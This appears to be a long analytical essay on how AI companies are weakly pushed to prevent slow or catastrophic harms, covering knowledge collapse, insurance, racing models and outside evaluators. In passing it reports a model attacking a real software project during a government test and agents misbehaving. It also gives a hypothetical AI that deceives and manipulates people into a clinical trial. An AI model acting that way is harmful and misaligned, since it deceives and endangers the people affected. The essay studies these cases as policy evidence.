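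Persuasion is also different from epistemic erosion. Velez and colleagues measured what people believed about one policy, not how well they formed beliefs. Their comparison group used an ordinary chatbot, so any effect of chatbots in general would have appeared in both groups and cancelled out.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* comes slightly closer to measuring people's thinking. Its participants became less confident in their political beliefs after talking to an AI, and the effect lasted for up to 21 days. The AI could not make them more confident, even when researchers told it to. But lower confidence is not necessarily a harm, because people who were too sure of their beliefs would be better off less sure.

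### Shared knowledge

AI could also damage the knowledge that people produce together, even if each person benefits from using it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) study this possibility in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, people need general knowledge, such as how bonds and shares work, and specific knowledge, such as how much risk they can afford. When people work something out for themselves, they learn about their own situation and add a little to shared general knowledge. Good personal advice from an AI makes this effort less worthwhile, so people do less of it and general knowledge shrinks.

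Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, offer a simplified version:

$$G_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,G_t + \lambda e$$

where $G_t$ is the stock of general knowledge in year $t$, $\delta$ is the share that becomes outdated or forgotten each year, $e$ is the average person's effort and $\lambda$ is how much a unit of effort adds to the stock.

Suppose 5% of a stock of knowledge disappears each year and people's effort exactly replaces it. If AI then halves that effort, the stock falls by 2.5% in the first year and by 20% within ten years, and eventually settles at half its original level. A company that looked at the first year's figures would see very little wrong.

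In the full model, the decline can reinforce itself. With less general knowledge, people gain less from their own effort, so they reduce it further. If effort responds strongly enough to what people gain from it, and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse.

No user has a reason to complain at any point along the way. Each person makes the best choice available and gets better advice than they would have had without AI. The loss falls on later users, who inherit less knowledge. The model even implies that society can be better off with less accurate AI, but a company that deliberately made its advice worse would lose customers to one that didn't. (Pooling human knowledge more effectively also helps, without making the advice any worse.)

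Whether this will happen depends mostly on how much people reduce their effort. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured this, and they also question the assumption that AI can't add to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address the second point in an extension where some knowledge survives if AI can generate its own data. The argument therefore applies less as AI becomes able to discover more for itself.

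The real-world evidence is suggestive at best. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may still be thinking through problems and discussing them in private chats and company wikis instead. Other studies find that AI makes customer-support staff and professional writers more productive. If they spend the time they save on harder problems, shared knowledge could grow.

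Similar dangers appear in other recent models with different assumptions. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, show that replacing several specialised sources with one global AI makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can either learn for themselves or copy an AI that tracks what the population believes. Copying brings no lasting benefit to the group unless people relearn something for themselves when a copied answer fails, a habit that epistemic erosion would weaken. None of these models estimates how likely the harm is or when it would arrive, so they are more useful as a guide to where to look for it than as evidence that it exists.

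### The first social media verdict

Social media is probably the closest precedent for a digital product that harms people gradually while they enjoy using it. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Instagram, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who says her addiction to their platforms began in childhood. The $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*) came about 21 years after YouTube launched and 16 years after Instagram did.

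A jury decided that Meta had built its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July and YouTube did the same a few days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026), so the companies may never have to pay.

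The verdict is evidence that claims over gradual harm can succeed. Anxiety and depression, like lung disease, have many causes, and smokers lost their lawsuits for decades when tobacco companies disputed what had made them ill. This jury still held two companies responsible for an injury that had no single date or cause. AI companies whose chatbots appear to make young people dependent are likely to face similar lawsuits.

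But one person's successful claim doesn't establish how much social media has harmed the average teenager. Such a claim would also be harder to bring over epistemic erosion. This plaintiff could describe a serious injury to herself, while someone who has become a little more gullible over ten years has no diagnosis and probably doesn't know it has happened.

The award is also very small for companies of this size. Discounted at 12% a year, $6 million due in 2026 was worth about $1 million when Instagram launched. One such award is unlikely to affect either company's share price or to justify redesigning a product that earns more the longer people use it. Investors have more reason to care about how many other claims succeed, since a thousand similar awards would total $6 billion. The finding about design could matter more than the sum if it survives the appeals, because each young user harmed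 by the same features could then bring a new claim.

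## Catastrophes that have not yet happened

Unlike gradual harm, which somebody could detect from signs such as falling scores in supervised tests, a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no traces. If an AI system could bring down a country's power grid, its maker's sales, complaints and legal bills in the year before it did so could look just like those of a company with a harmless system. The maker could still point to its safety record, but a few years without a disaster are very weak evidence about the risk of rare ones.

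### What a clean record can show

Suppose a company's AI has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The probability of going $n$ years without one is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the yearly chance, so the company has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. After ten years, about nine in ten companies running this risk could truthfully tell their customers that their AI had never caused a catastrophe.

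We can also use a record of $n$ years without a catastrophe to rule out high risks. Statisticians usually reject any yearly risk that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, which means any risk above $1-0.05^{1/n}$.

| Years without a catastrophe | Chance of this record if the yearly risk is 1% | Highest yearly risk not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 4 | 96% | 53% |
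| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 30 | 74% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | 1% |

By late 2026 the public had been using ChatGPT for four years. At 95% confidence, four years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly risks above about 53%, and it would take almost 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out a yearly risk of 1%.

Even this assumes that the risk stays the same, which is unlikely when companies release more capable models every few months. Suppose the risk was 1% in the first year and doubled every year after that. There would still be an 86% chance of four years without a catastrophe, and the risk in the fifth year would be 16%. The record can never include human extinction, because nobody would be alive to record it.

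It is therefore hard to tell a careful company from a lucky one. Suppose one AI company spends $200 million a year on precautions that cut its yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, and an otherwise identical rival spends nothing. After four years both will very probably have clean records, and the careful company will be $800 million poorer. An investor who can't see what a company spends, and who initially thinks it equally likely to be careful or careless, should raise the probability that it is careful from 50% to 50.9% after four clean years.

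Investors could look at the precautions instead of the results, but they would have to guess whether the $200 million had made a catastrophe ten times less likely, because no disaster has tested those precautions.

### Why nobody charges for the risk in advance

Customers and courts mostly react to failures that have already happened. A company that caused a large enough disaster would be unable to pay the damages, and the worst outcomes would leave no courts and nobody to sue.

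Insurers could in principle charge a careless company more before anything went wrong, but they normally base their prices on past losses. Car insurers have many past losses to draw on. Allen (2026) points out in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that they paid for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which dates from 1959 and has influenced car design for decades by rating how well cars do in crash tests. There is no similar record of losses from AI catastrophes.

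Insurers' standard test of whether they can cover a new kind of risk is a set of nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI, which failed three outright. One was the maximum possible loss, and another was information asymmetry, because a business knows far more than its insurer about how it uses AI. Allen gives the third as the frequency of losses in one passage and their average size in another. The size of a typical loss is hard to estimate. A mistake by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline C$812, while Anthropic agreed to a copyright settlement of $1.5 billion.

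Insurers also depend on their customers not all having accidents at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of making a claim this year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100, and there will almost certainly be fewer than 140. But if all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model and would make claims only because of a single fault in it, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 10,000. The expected number of claims is still 100, but in most years the insurer would collect its premiums, pay nothing, and learn as little from its clean record as the AI company does.

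### Insurers leave AI out of their policies

Many insurers have responded by seeking to exclude AI from their policies. In 2025 W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because someone alleged that AI was involved. The exclusion applies to policies that protect company directors, professionals accused of mistakes, and people who manage money for others.

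Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has written three exclusions for general business policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. Joe Lam, who helped write them, argues in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that insurers who couldn't limit what they covered might refuse to insure a business at all.

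More than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to Allen. Insurers with approval may still choose not to use the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who specialises in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects rapid adoption, but that some insurers might cover AI for an extra premium. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the market in September 2026 as still split, with no clear standard. A month later John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

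A few insurers do offer cover. Since June 2026, CFC has explicitly covered AI in seven types of policy. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and now insures its performance, and Beazley asks customers how they govern their use of AI before insuring them. Insurers could make their customers safer through evaluations and questions like these. But Allen puts the upper limits of such policies at $25–50 million per customer.

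The exclusions are mostly a response to ordinary lawsuits. AI-related cases rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and McMullin says most of the litigation so far has involved issues such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination. Insurers are therefore gathering loss data on copyright disputes but still have none on a catastrophe. A broad exclusion written in response to these lawsuits would also remove cover for catastrophes.

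Businesses may not buy much catastrophe cover until a catastrophe has happened. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But their answers did not commit them to buying it, and an insurance executive quoted in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026) expects a harder conversation when customers have to pay.

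An AI company that loses its insurance may be no less careful, because it then has to pay for its own accidents, up to everything it owns. This avoids the moral hazard that insurance can create. But the company also has no premium that would rise today because of a danger several years away. Compulsory insurance might restore that early cost, if insurers could work out what to charge.

### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

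In the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI without adequate safeguards, Nolan reports. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company adds that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident. It also says its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026).

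Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover one loss, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. OpenAI's insurance is reportedly capped at about $300 million, so a $100 billion disaster would cost more than 300 times what it covers.

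Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company's prospectus contains 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the filing from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, had 50,400, so length is a poor guide to how dangerous a company thinks its product is.

The warnings in Anthropic's filing did not put investors off. AI shares rallied in Tokyo the next day, though investors were also seeing the company's revenue figures. Shareholders can sensibly ignore the most extreme warning. If AI destroyed civilisation, shares in a supermarket chain would be worthless too, so selling Anthropic to buy the supermarket gives no protection. The risk of extinction therefore gives investors no financial reason to value a careful AI company above a careless one.

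### Owners and staff would suffer too

A strong objection to the idea that companies have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe is that an AI catastrophe might kill their owners and staff along with everyone else, ending their profits immediately. DuPont, by contrast, could release PFOA into a river for decades and remain in business. AI companies shouldn't need customers or courts to give them a reason to avoid a catastrophe.

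Some people in the industry fear such catastrophes. Semafor reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. More than 1,300 employees of such companies have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI.

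*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) tests whether self-interest would be enough. In its model, two companies each choose how fast to develop AI, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and can change speed at any time. A company's capability is the sum of its past development. Safety knowledge improves at a constant speed $g$, which is slower than full speed and not controlled by either company.

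There is no danger while the more capable company stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster can strike at any moment, and it permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then the first company earns profits at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_1-\beta A_2}$$

where $A_1$ is its own capability and $A_2$ is its rival's. Its profits rise at rate $\alpha$ as its own AI improves and fall at rate $\beta$ as its rival's does. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both companies earn more when they advance together. Each tries to maximise the present value of its profits, allowing for the chance that a disaster will end them.

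In the simplest version, the risk is zero up to the safe level and jumps to a constant yearly rate beyond it. The companies' behavior then depends on how that rate compares with two thresholds, $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, with time measured in years, and that safety knowledge improves at half the full speed of development. If both companies race at full speed, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep to the speed of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow by 5% a year but there is no danger. Racing therefore adds five percentage points of growth, so the companies would rather race if the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, even if they could trust each other completely.

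Above 5%, both companies would be better off pacing. But a company that slows down alone loses ten points of its own growth while its rival keeps racing. So between 5% and 10%, each company will pace if it expects the other to pace, and race if it expects the other to race whatever happens. Above 10%, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a company can gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

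| What the companies do, starting level with each other at the edge of safety | Safety improves at half of full speed | Safety improves at 90% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Risk below 5% a year | Risk below 1% |
| Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other | 5–10% | 1–2% |
| Can pace, and won't both race forever | Above 10% | Above 2% |

Faster safety research makes restraint more likely because the companies give up less growth by waiting for it.

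The model supports part of the objection. Two selfish companies can slow down without a regulator if the danger is great enough, and the threat that both will race if either cheats can help keep them from cheating. But they accept very high risks before they slow down. A company that raced for ten years at a risk of just under 5% a year would have about a 39% chance of destroying its own business.

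A high risk does not always lead to restraint, either. Suppose the yearly risk is 12%, but both companies are already well beyond the safe level. On the figures above, they would pause only if safety research could catch up within about five years. Otherwise they would race, because they would lose more from several years without growth, while still exposed to the danger, than they would gain from eventual safety.

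### Discounting and secrecy

The discount rate affects the thresholds when the danger grows as companies get further ahead of safety research. The profits from racing then come before the worst risks, so a company that discounts heavily gives those risks less weight. If the risk beyond the safe level is constant, the discount rate doesn't change the thresholds, because the extra growth and the extra danger begin at the same time.

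Fudenberg and Koh convert a growing risk into an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing from the edge of safety as attractive as it is under the growing risk. Suppose the yearly risk starts at zero and rises by 0.6 percentage points for every year of racing. At a 12% discount rate, the effective hazard is about 5.5%, which is high enough for the companies to agree on pacing. At a 20% discount rate, it is only about 3.7%, so they race. Discounting made DuPont's penalties weak in the same way, though here the company is discounting its own destruction.

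Secrecy also makes restraint harder. A company that can hide its models until release can race ahead while its rival still believes both are pacing. With a constant risk of 5.5% a year, the companies in the example could keep pacing only if neither could hide its progress for more than about a year and a half. If the risk were higher, they could keep pacing even if progress could stay hidden for longer. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would help.

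### When the winner takes the prize

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach a gloomier answer with another 2026 model (summarised in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). In their model, companies race to be the first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. As more companies join, each spends a larger share on speed, and the race becomes faster and more dangerous.

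Companies may race even when they expect a net loss. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each company 100, and two companies are already racing, with a 10% chance of causing one. A third company that stays out loses 10 on average. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 12%, but its chance of winning the prize is worth 4, so its average loss is only 8. It therefore joins, although all three would be better off if nobody raced.

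Fear of a catastrophe is a poor reason for a third company to stay out of AI development, because the catastrophe would hit the company whether or not it took part. The same reasoning could explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, and why they ask for rules that bind everyone. A company that could credibly commit to moving slowly would also help, because its competitors should respond by slowing down.

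The two models differ partly because companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and react, while Fudenberg and Koh describe the other model as one where each company makes a single, final decision. Real AI companies do react to each other, which makes restraint more plausible, but less so because there are more than two of them and they often keep unreleased work secret from rivals.

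### One company's loss and everybody's

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company counts only its own lost profits. They note that counting any of society's losses would make it easier for companies to slow down. How much easier depends on the size of those losses. Suppose a disaster would cost other people nine times as much as it cost the companies. In a rough one-year comparison, five points of extra growth would then justify a risk of only 0.5%, not 5%. (People outside the companies would also benefit from faster progress, which would raise that figure somewhat.)

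An owner who expected to die in the disaster would have more to lose than money. But a completely selfish owner would count only their own life, out of about eight billion.

Both models also assume that companies know how large the risk is, so they leave out the problem with clean records. If the true risk is 12% a year and managers believe it is 3%, they will race, however much they value their lives. Resignations could make this worse, because when researchers leave over work they think is too dangerous, decisions fall to colleagues who are, on average, less worried.

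Fear of a sudden catastrophe can motivate a company to be careful now, unlike fear of a lawsuit in 2050. Some owners and staff may also care about other people regardless of profit. But a company acting only out of self-interest can accept far more risk than the public would.

### Whether near misses can supply the missing signal

A near miss is an incident that did little damage but shows how a larger one could happen. Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they could provide evidence about a company's safety much sooner. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe. A careless company with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe can then expect four near misses in four years, and a careful one with a 0.1% risk can expect 0.4. An investor who initially thinks a company is 50% likely to be careful should raise that estimate to 97% after four years without a near miss, but only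 to 50.9% after four years without a catastrophe.

Nobody knows how many near misses to expect before a catastrophe that has never happened. Outsiders also see only the incidents that someone finds and reports, so a company that searches hard and publishes everything will look more dangerous than one that doesn't search.

There were several near misses in 2026. In July, one of Anthropic's models attacked a real software project during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which says the attack caused no harm. OpenAI has published a series of cases in which its own agents misbehaved. The institute's test gives outsiders better evidence in one respect, because Anthropic did not control what the institute reported. OpenAI's list is hard to compare with a competitor's, because a shorter list could mean better behaviour or less disclosure.

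Any effect of these incidents on the companies' income is hard to find. The institute published its investigation in October, so Anthropic's third-quarter revenue can't reflect how customers reacted to it. A better test would be whether customers cancelled contracts or bought less in the weeks after publication, but the companies don't publish figures that detailed.

Valuations don't show a clear effect either. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so there is no market price from before the October report for comparison. Its expected valuation fell in early November, but so did technology shares generally, and the record share sale still went ahead a few weeks after the report. Investors had certainly heard about the problem. The interviewer in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* remarks that hardly a week passes without news of a model "going rogue" and asks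 an analyst what this means for people buying the shares.

Anthropic's customers may have had little reason to react to the July incident, since none of them lost anything, and a buyer could take the lack of harm as reassurance. Courts usually require an injury before awarding compensation, although some scholars have proposed damages for near misses.

A near miss seems most likely to affect release decisions, because a company can act on what it learns without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic tells investors that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its evaluations or monitoring show that a model needs more testing. But its clearest recent example of restraint, the training delay in November 2026, isn't evidence of this effect, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

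## Ways to make the cost arrive sooner

The most obvious way to offset a long delay is to raise the penalty. At a 12% discount rate, a penalty due in thirty years has to be about 30 times as large as one due today to have the same present value. A $1 billion penalty would have to become about $30 billion, which many companies couldn't pay. Shapira and Zingales point out that a larger penalty also gives a company more reason to hide what it knows.

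Most other proposals are meant to shorten the delay, either by revealing the harm earlier or by making the company pay sooner than a court normally would.

### Finding the harm earlier

Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep at least 15% of what the company pays. Shapira and Zingales want similar rewards for exposing pollution. Scores of people inside DuPont knew about PFOA's effects, but none went to the regulator. One later explained, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family." Shapira and Zingales think somebody would have come forward for tens of millions of dollars. Their evidence comes from tax, securities and government fraud, where rewards do seem to expose misconduct.

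These rewards are harder to apply to slow harms from AI, because the whistleblower receives a share of a penalty. If staff learned that a tutoring program was stunting pupils' skills, there might be no penalty to share for ten years, or ever. For the reward to come soon after the tip, the law would have to punish the company for concealing the harm. Even then, staff could not report a harm that nobody at the company had studied.

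Courts can order a company to pay for independent research, or for regular medical checks on people exposed to its product. For example, a study funded by a legal settlement linked the chemical PFOA to six diseases. For an AI tutoring program, the equivalent of a medical check might be a yearly supervised test that students take without AI. The main drawback is that somebody has to sue first, so the research may start years after the harm.

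Public records can sometimes reveal harm without a lawsuit. Shapira and Zingales note that researchers in Scandinavia can study the long-term effects of pollution at no extra cost to companies, because everyone has health insurance and privacy rules are less of an obstacle. National exam results could similarly help reveal the effects of AI tutoring if schools recorded which programs their pupils used.

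Courts can also discourage companies from destroying evidence. When DuPont's leading PFOA toxicologist destroyed notes, the judge ruled that jurors should draw conclusions against the company. A similar rule for missing chatbot logs would remove much of the benefit of deleting them. Shapira and Zingales also suggest taxing confidential settlements, because a plaintiff can usually get more money by promising silence, even though documents from one lawsuit often alert other victims.

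Incident reporting means telling a regulator when something goes wrong, even if it hurt nobody. A 2025 California law gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Companies seem to report more when they have less fear of punishment, as they did when the EPA offered reduced penalties in 1991. But leniency also means a smaller penalty for whatever they report.

Someone then has to work out what the incident means. In July 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, set out which questions an outside investigation of a misbehaving AI agent should try to answer and what access the investigators might need. Such an investigation would help most with near misses, but a gradual loss of skill produces no incident to report.

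### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that Anthropic's employees have, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's staff had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

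METR publishes its own conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto them but can require METR to remove some sensitive information. An evaluator with early access to a model could notice a danger before the company sells it, whereas a customer would have to wait for something to go wrong.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Investors could not have learned this from years without a disaster.

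Readers still have to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

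In the blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It had also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, which may ease the staffing problem but doesn't give it the legal powers of a bank supervisor.

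More access also creates more opportunities for theft. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

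A critical report costs a company money only if somebody acts on it. METR published its two Anthropic reports two weeks before the company's record share sale, but it agreed that the risk was low, which gave investors little reason to withdraw, so the effect of a damaging report is still unknown. Evaluators like METR study models and the companies that build them, and would probably not notice harms that appear elsewhere, such as pupils getting worse at algebra.

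### Charging for the wait

Even after people know about a harm, a company can gain by delaying payment. Prejudgment interest reduces that gain by adding interest to the damages for the time before the final judgment. The table shows what $1 billion in damages is worth today, in millions of dollars, to a company that discounts at 12%.

| Interest added | Payment after 10 years | Payment after 30 years |
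|---|---|---|
| None | 322 | 33 |
| 8% simple | 580 | 113 |
| 8% compound | 695 | 336 |
| 12% compound | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Most American courts that award prejudgment interest use simple interest, which doesn't add interest on earlier interest. Shapira and Zingales recommend compounding it at the company's borrowing rate and making it easier for victims to get. To get it under the state law that applied to DuPont's injury cases, victims had to show that they had wanted to settle all along and the company had not.

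However, interest usually starts only when the victim has a claim. If a patient's kidneys fail eight years after an AI system sets the wrong dose, the interest may cover the years in court but not the eight years before them. Interest therefore discourages companies from stalling in court but does little about latent harm. It could also make the bill too large to pay, since $1 billion grows to about $10 billion after thirty years at 8%. Shapira and Zingales suggest that judges could restrict dividends and share buybacks before a verdict, although this would burden companies that later win.

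A bond makes the company set money aside before it does anything dangerous. Trout cites a 2019 study by the economist Judson Boomhower of what happened when Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to buy bonds against clean-up costs. Small producers did much less environmental damage afterwards, partly because some of the worst polluters left the business.

Bonds are better at ensuring that the money exists than at overcoming discounting. Suppose an AI company deposits $100 million for thirty years at 4% interest when it could have earned 12% elsewhere. Getting the deposit back with interest is worth only about $11 million today, so the company effectively gives up the other $89 million however carefully it behaves. The $11 million at stake is still a stronger incentive than an ordinary $100 million penalty due in thirty years, which is worth about $3 million today. But a bond is an expensive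 way to create that incentive, and start-ups might not be able to afford the deposit.

Companies can also hold back executives' pay and cancel it if a product turns out to be harmful. Banking shows why this is appealing. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, in *The Wages of Failure* (2010), studied Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers and found that the top five executives at each bank together received about $2.4 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, the year both banks collapsed.

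Executives with a lot to lose didn't necessarily run safer banks. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found that many bank chiefs kept their shares and lost heavily. Banks whose chiefs' interests were most closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and possibly worse. For AI companies, this suggests that holding back pay as shares would mostly make executives care about the share price. Holding back a fixed sum, and cancelling it if the product hurts people, would be a more direct incentive for safety.

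The waiting period is also short compared with the time slow harms take to develop. British regulators made senior bankers wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses, then cut the wait to four years in 2025. If DuPont had held back its executives' 1984 bonuses for seven years, it would have released them in 1991, fourteen years before it paid the EPA $16.5 million.

### Punitive damages for near misses

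Interest and bonds still depend on a claim that somebody can bring and a company that can pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, proposes a way to charge for catastrophes that would leave neither. If an AI system does a small amount of harm in a way that shows it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophic risk. (Punitive damages are money awarded on top of compensation.)

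Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The victims can sue for their injuries as usual. But the case also shows that the AI will deceive people to reach a goal, which a more capable system might do on a much larger scale.

Suppose a company can pay at most $10 billion, and its AI has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company expects to pay only $10 million of it. If there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, a court could charge $9.9 billion for each near miss to make up the difference. The table shows how the result depends on the number of near misses. It leaves out ordinary compensation and assumes the company recovers financially after each payment.

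| Near misses per catastrophe | Average time between near misses | Punitive damages needed each time | Company's expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years | $99 billion | $110 million |
| 100 | 10 years | $9.9 billion | $1 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 year | $990 million | $1 billion |

The company would be willing to spend $200 million a year to remove the risk if there were 100 near misses per catastrophe, but not if there were only ten, because it could then pay only about a tenth of the damages needed. Weil accepts that the proposal works poorly when near misses are rare, and suggests that governments may then need to approve AI systems before release, as they do with drugs.

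American courts might not award such large sums. If the trial participants' injuries came to $5 million, punitive damages of $9.9 billion would be almost 2,000 times as large. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Juries may not calculate the risk carefully either. Shapira and Zingales found that in the first trials over PFOA injuries, the victims' only expert witness on the size of the penalty talked about how much money DuPont made per minute.

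A deeper objection is that a company might prevent near misses without reducing the underlying danger. In the clinical trial, the developer could try to make the AI honest, or it could add a cheap filter that blocks suspicious messages to patients. If the filter prevented 90% of near misses, the expected punitive damages would fall from $990 million a year to $99 million and the public would lose most of its warnings, but the risk of catastrophe would stay the same.

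Weil recognises this problem and proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. A company would then save little by installing the filter, because the cases it prevents would not have led to large punitive damages.

This removes the reward for hiding the warning signs, but the company would owe little for the underlying danger, even a severe one, if a cheap filter could have prevented the small harm. Courts would also need to know how each possible fix would affect a catastrophe that has never happened. The proposal is most convincing for dangers where small and large failures clearly have the same cause and nobody has found a cheap way to hide that cause.

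### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make a company pay for a risk every year, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose an insurer covers $10 billion of catastrophe losses. A careless company with a 1% yearly risk of such a loss should pay about $100 million a year, and a careful one with a 0.1% risk about $10 million. If the insurer can tell them apart, being careful saves $90 million a year from the start. If the policy covers only $50 million, close to the most that some AI policies now offer, being careful saves $450,000 a year.

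Insurance can also reduce the effect of discounting. Suppose a company could spend $10 million on a study to avoid a 5% chance of a $1 billion penalty in thirty years. At a 12% discount rate, that expected penalty is worth $1.7 million today, so the company skips the study. An insurer that invests safely at 4% would need to charge about $15 million now to cover the same expected penalty. If the insurer waived that charge for companies that did the study, the company would spend $10 million to save $15 million.

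Liability insurance makes the cost arrive sooner only if the policy covers harm from this year's sales no matter when the victims sue, and many policies don't. A company would have no reason to buy this longer cover voluntarily, because it values the distant penalty at much less than the premium. The law would have to require both the insurance and the longer cover.

Trout argues that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders, which are the accidents market forces do least to prevent. Managers also tend to be overconfident about disasters they have never seen, and insurers can help correct this.

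Some insurers do little to improve their clients' safety, even where there is room to improve it. Critics of relying on insurance point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, or that encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Others have done better by auditing clients, enforcing safety codes and paying for research.

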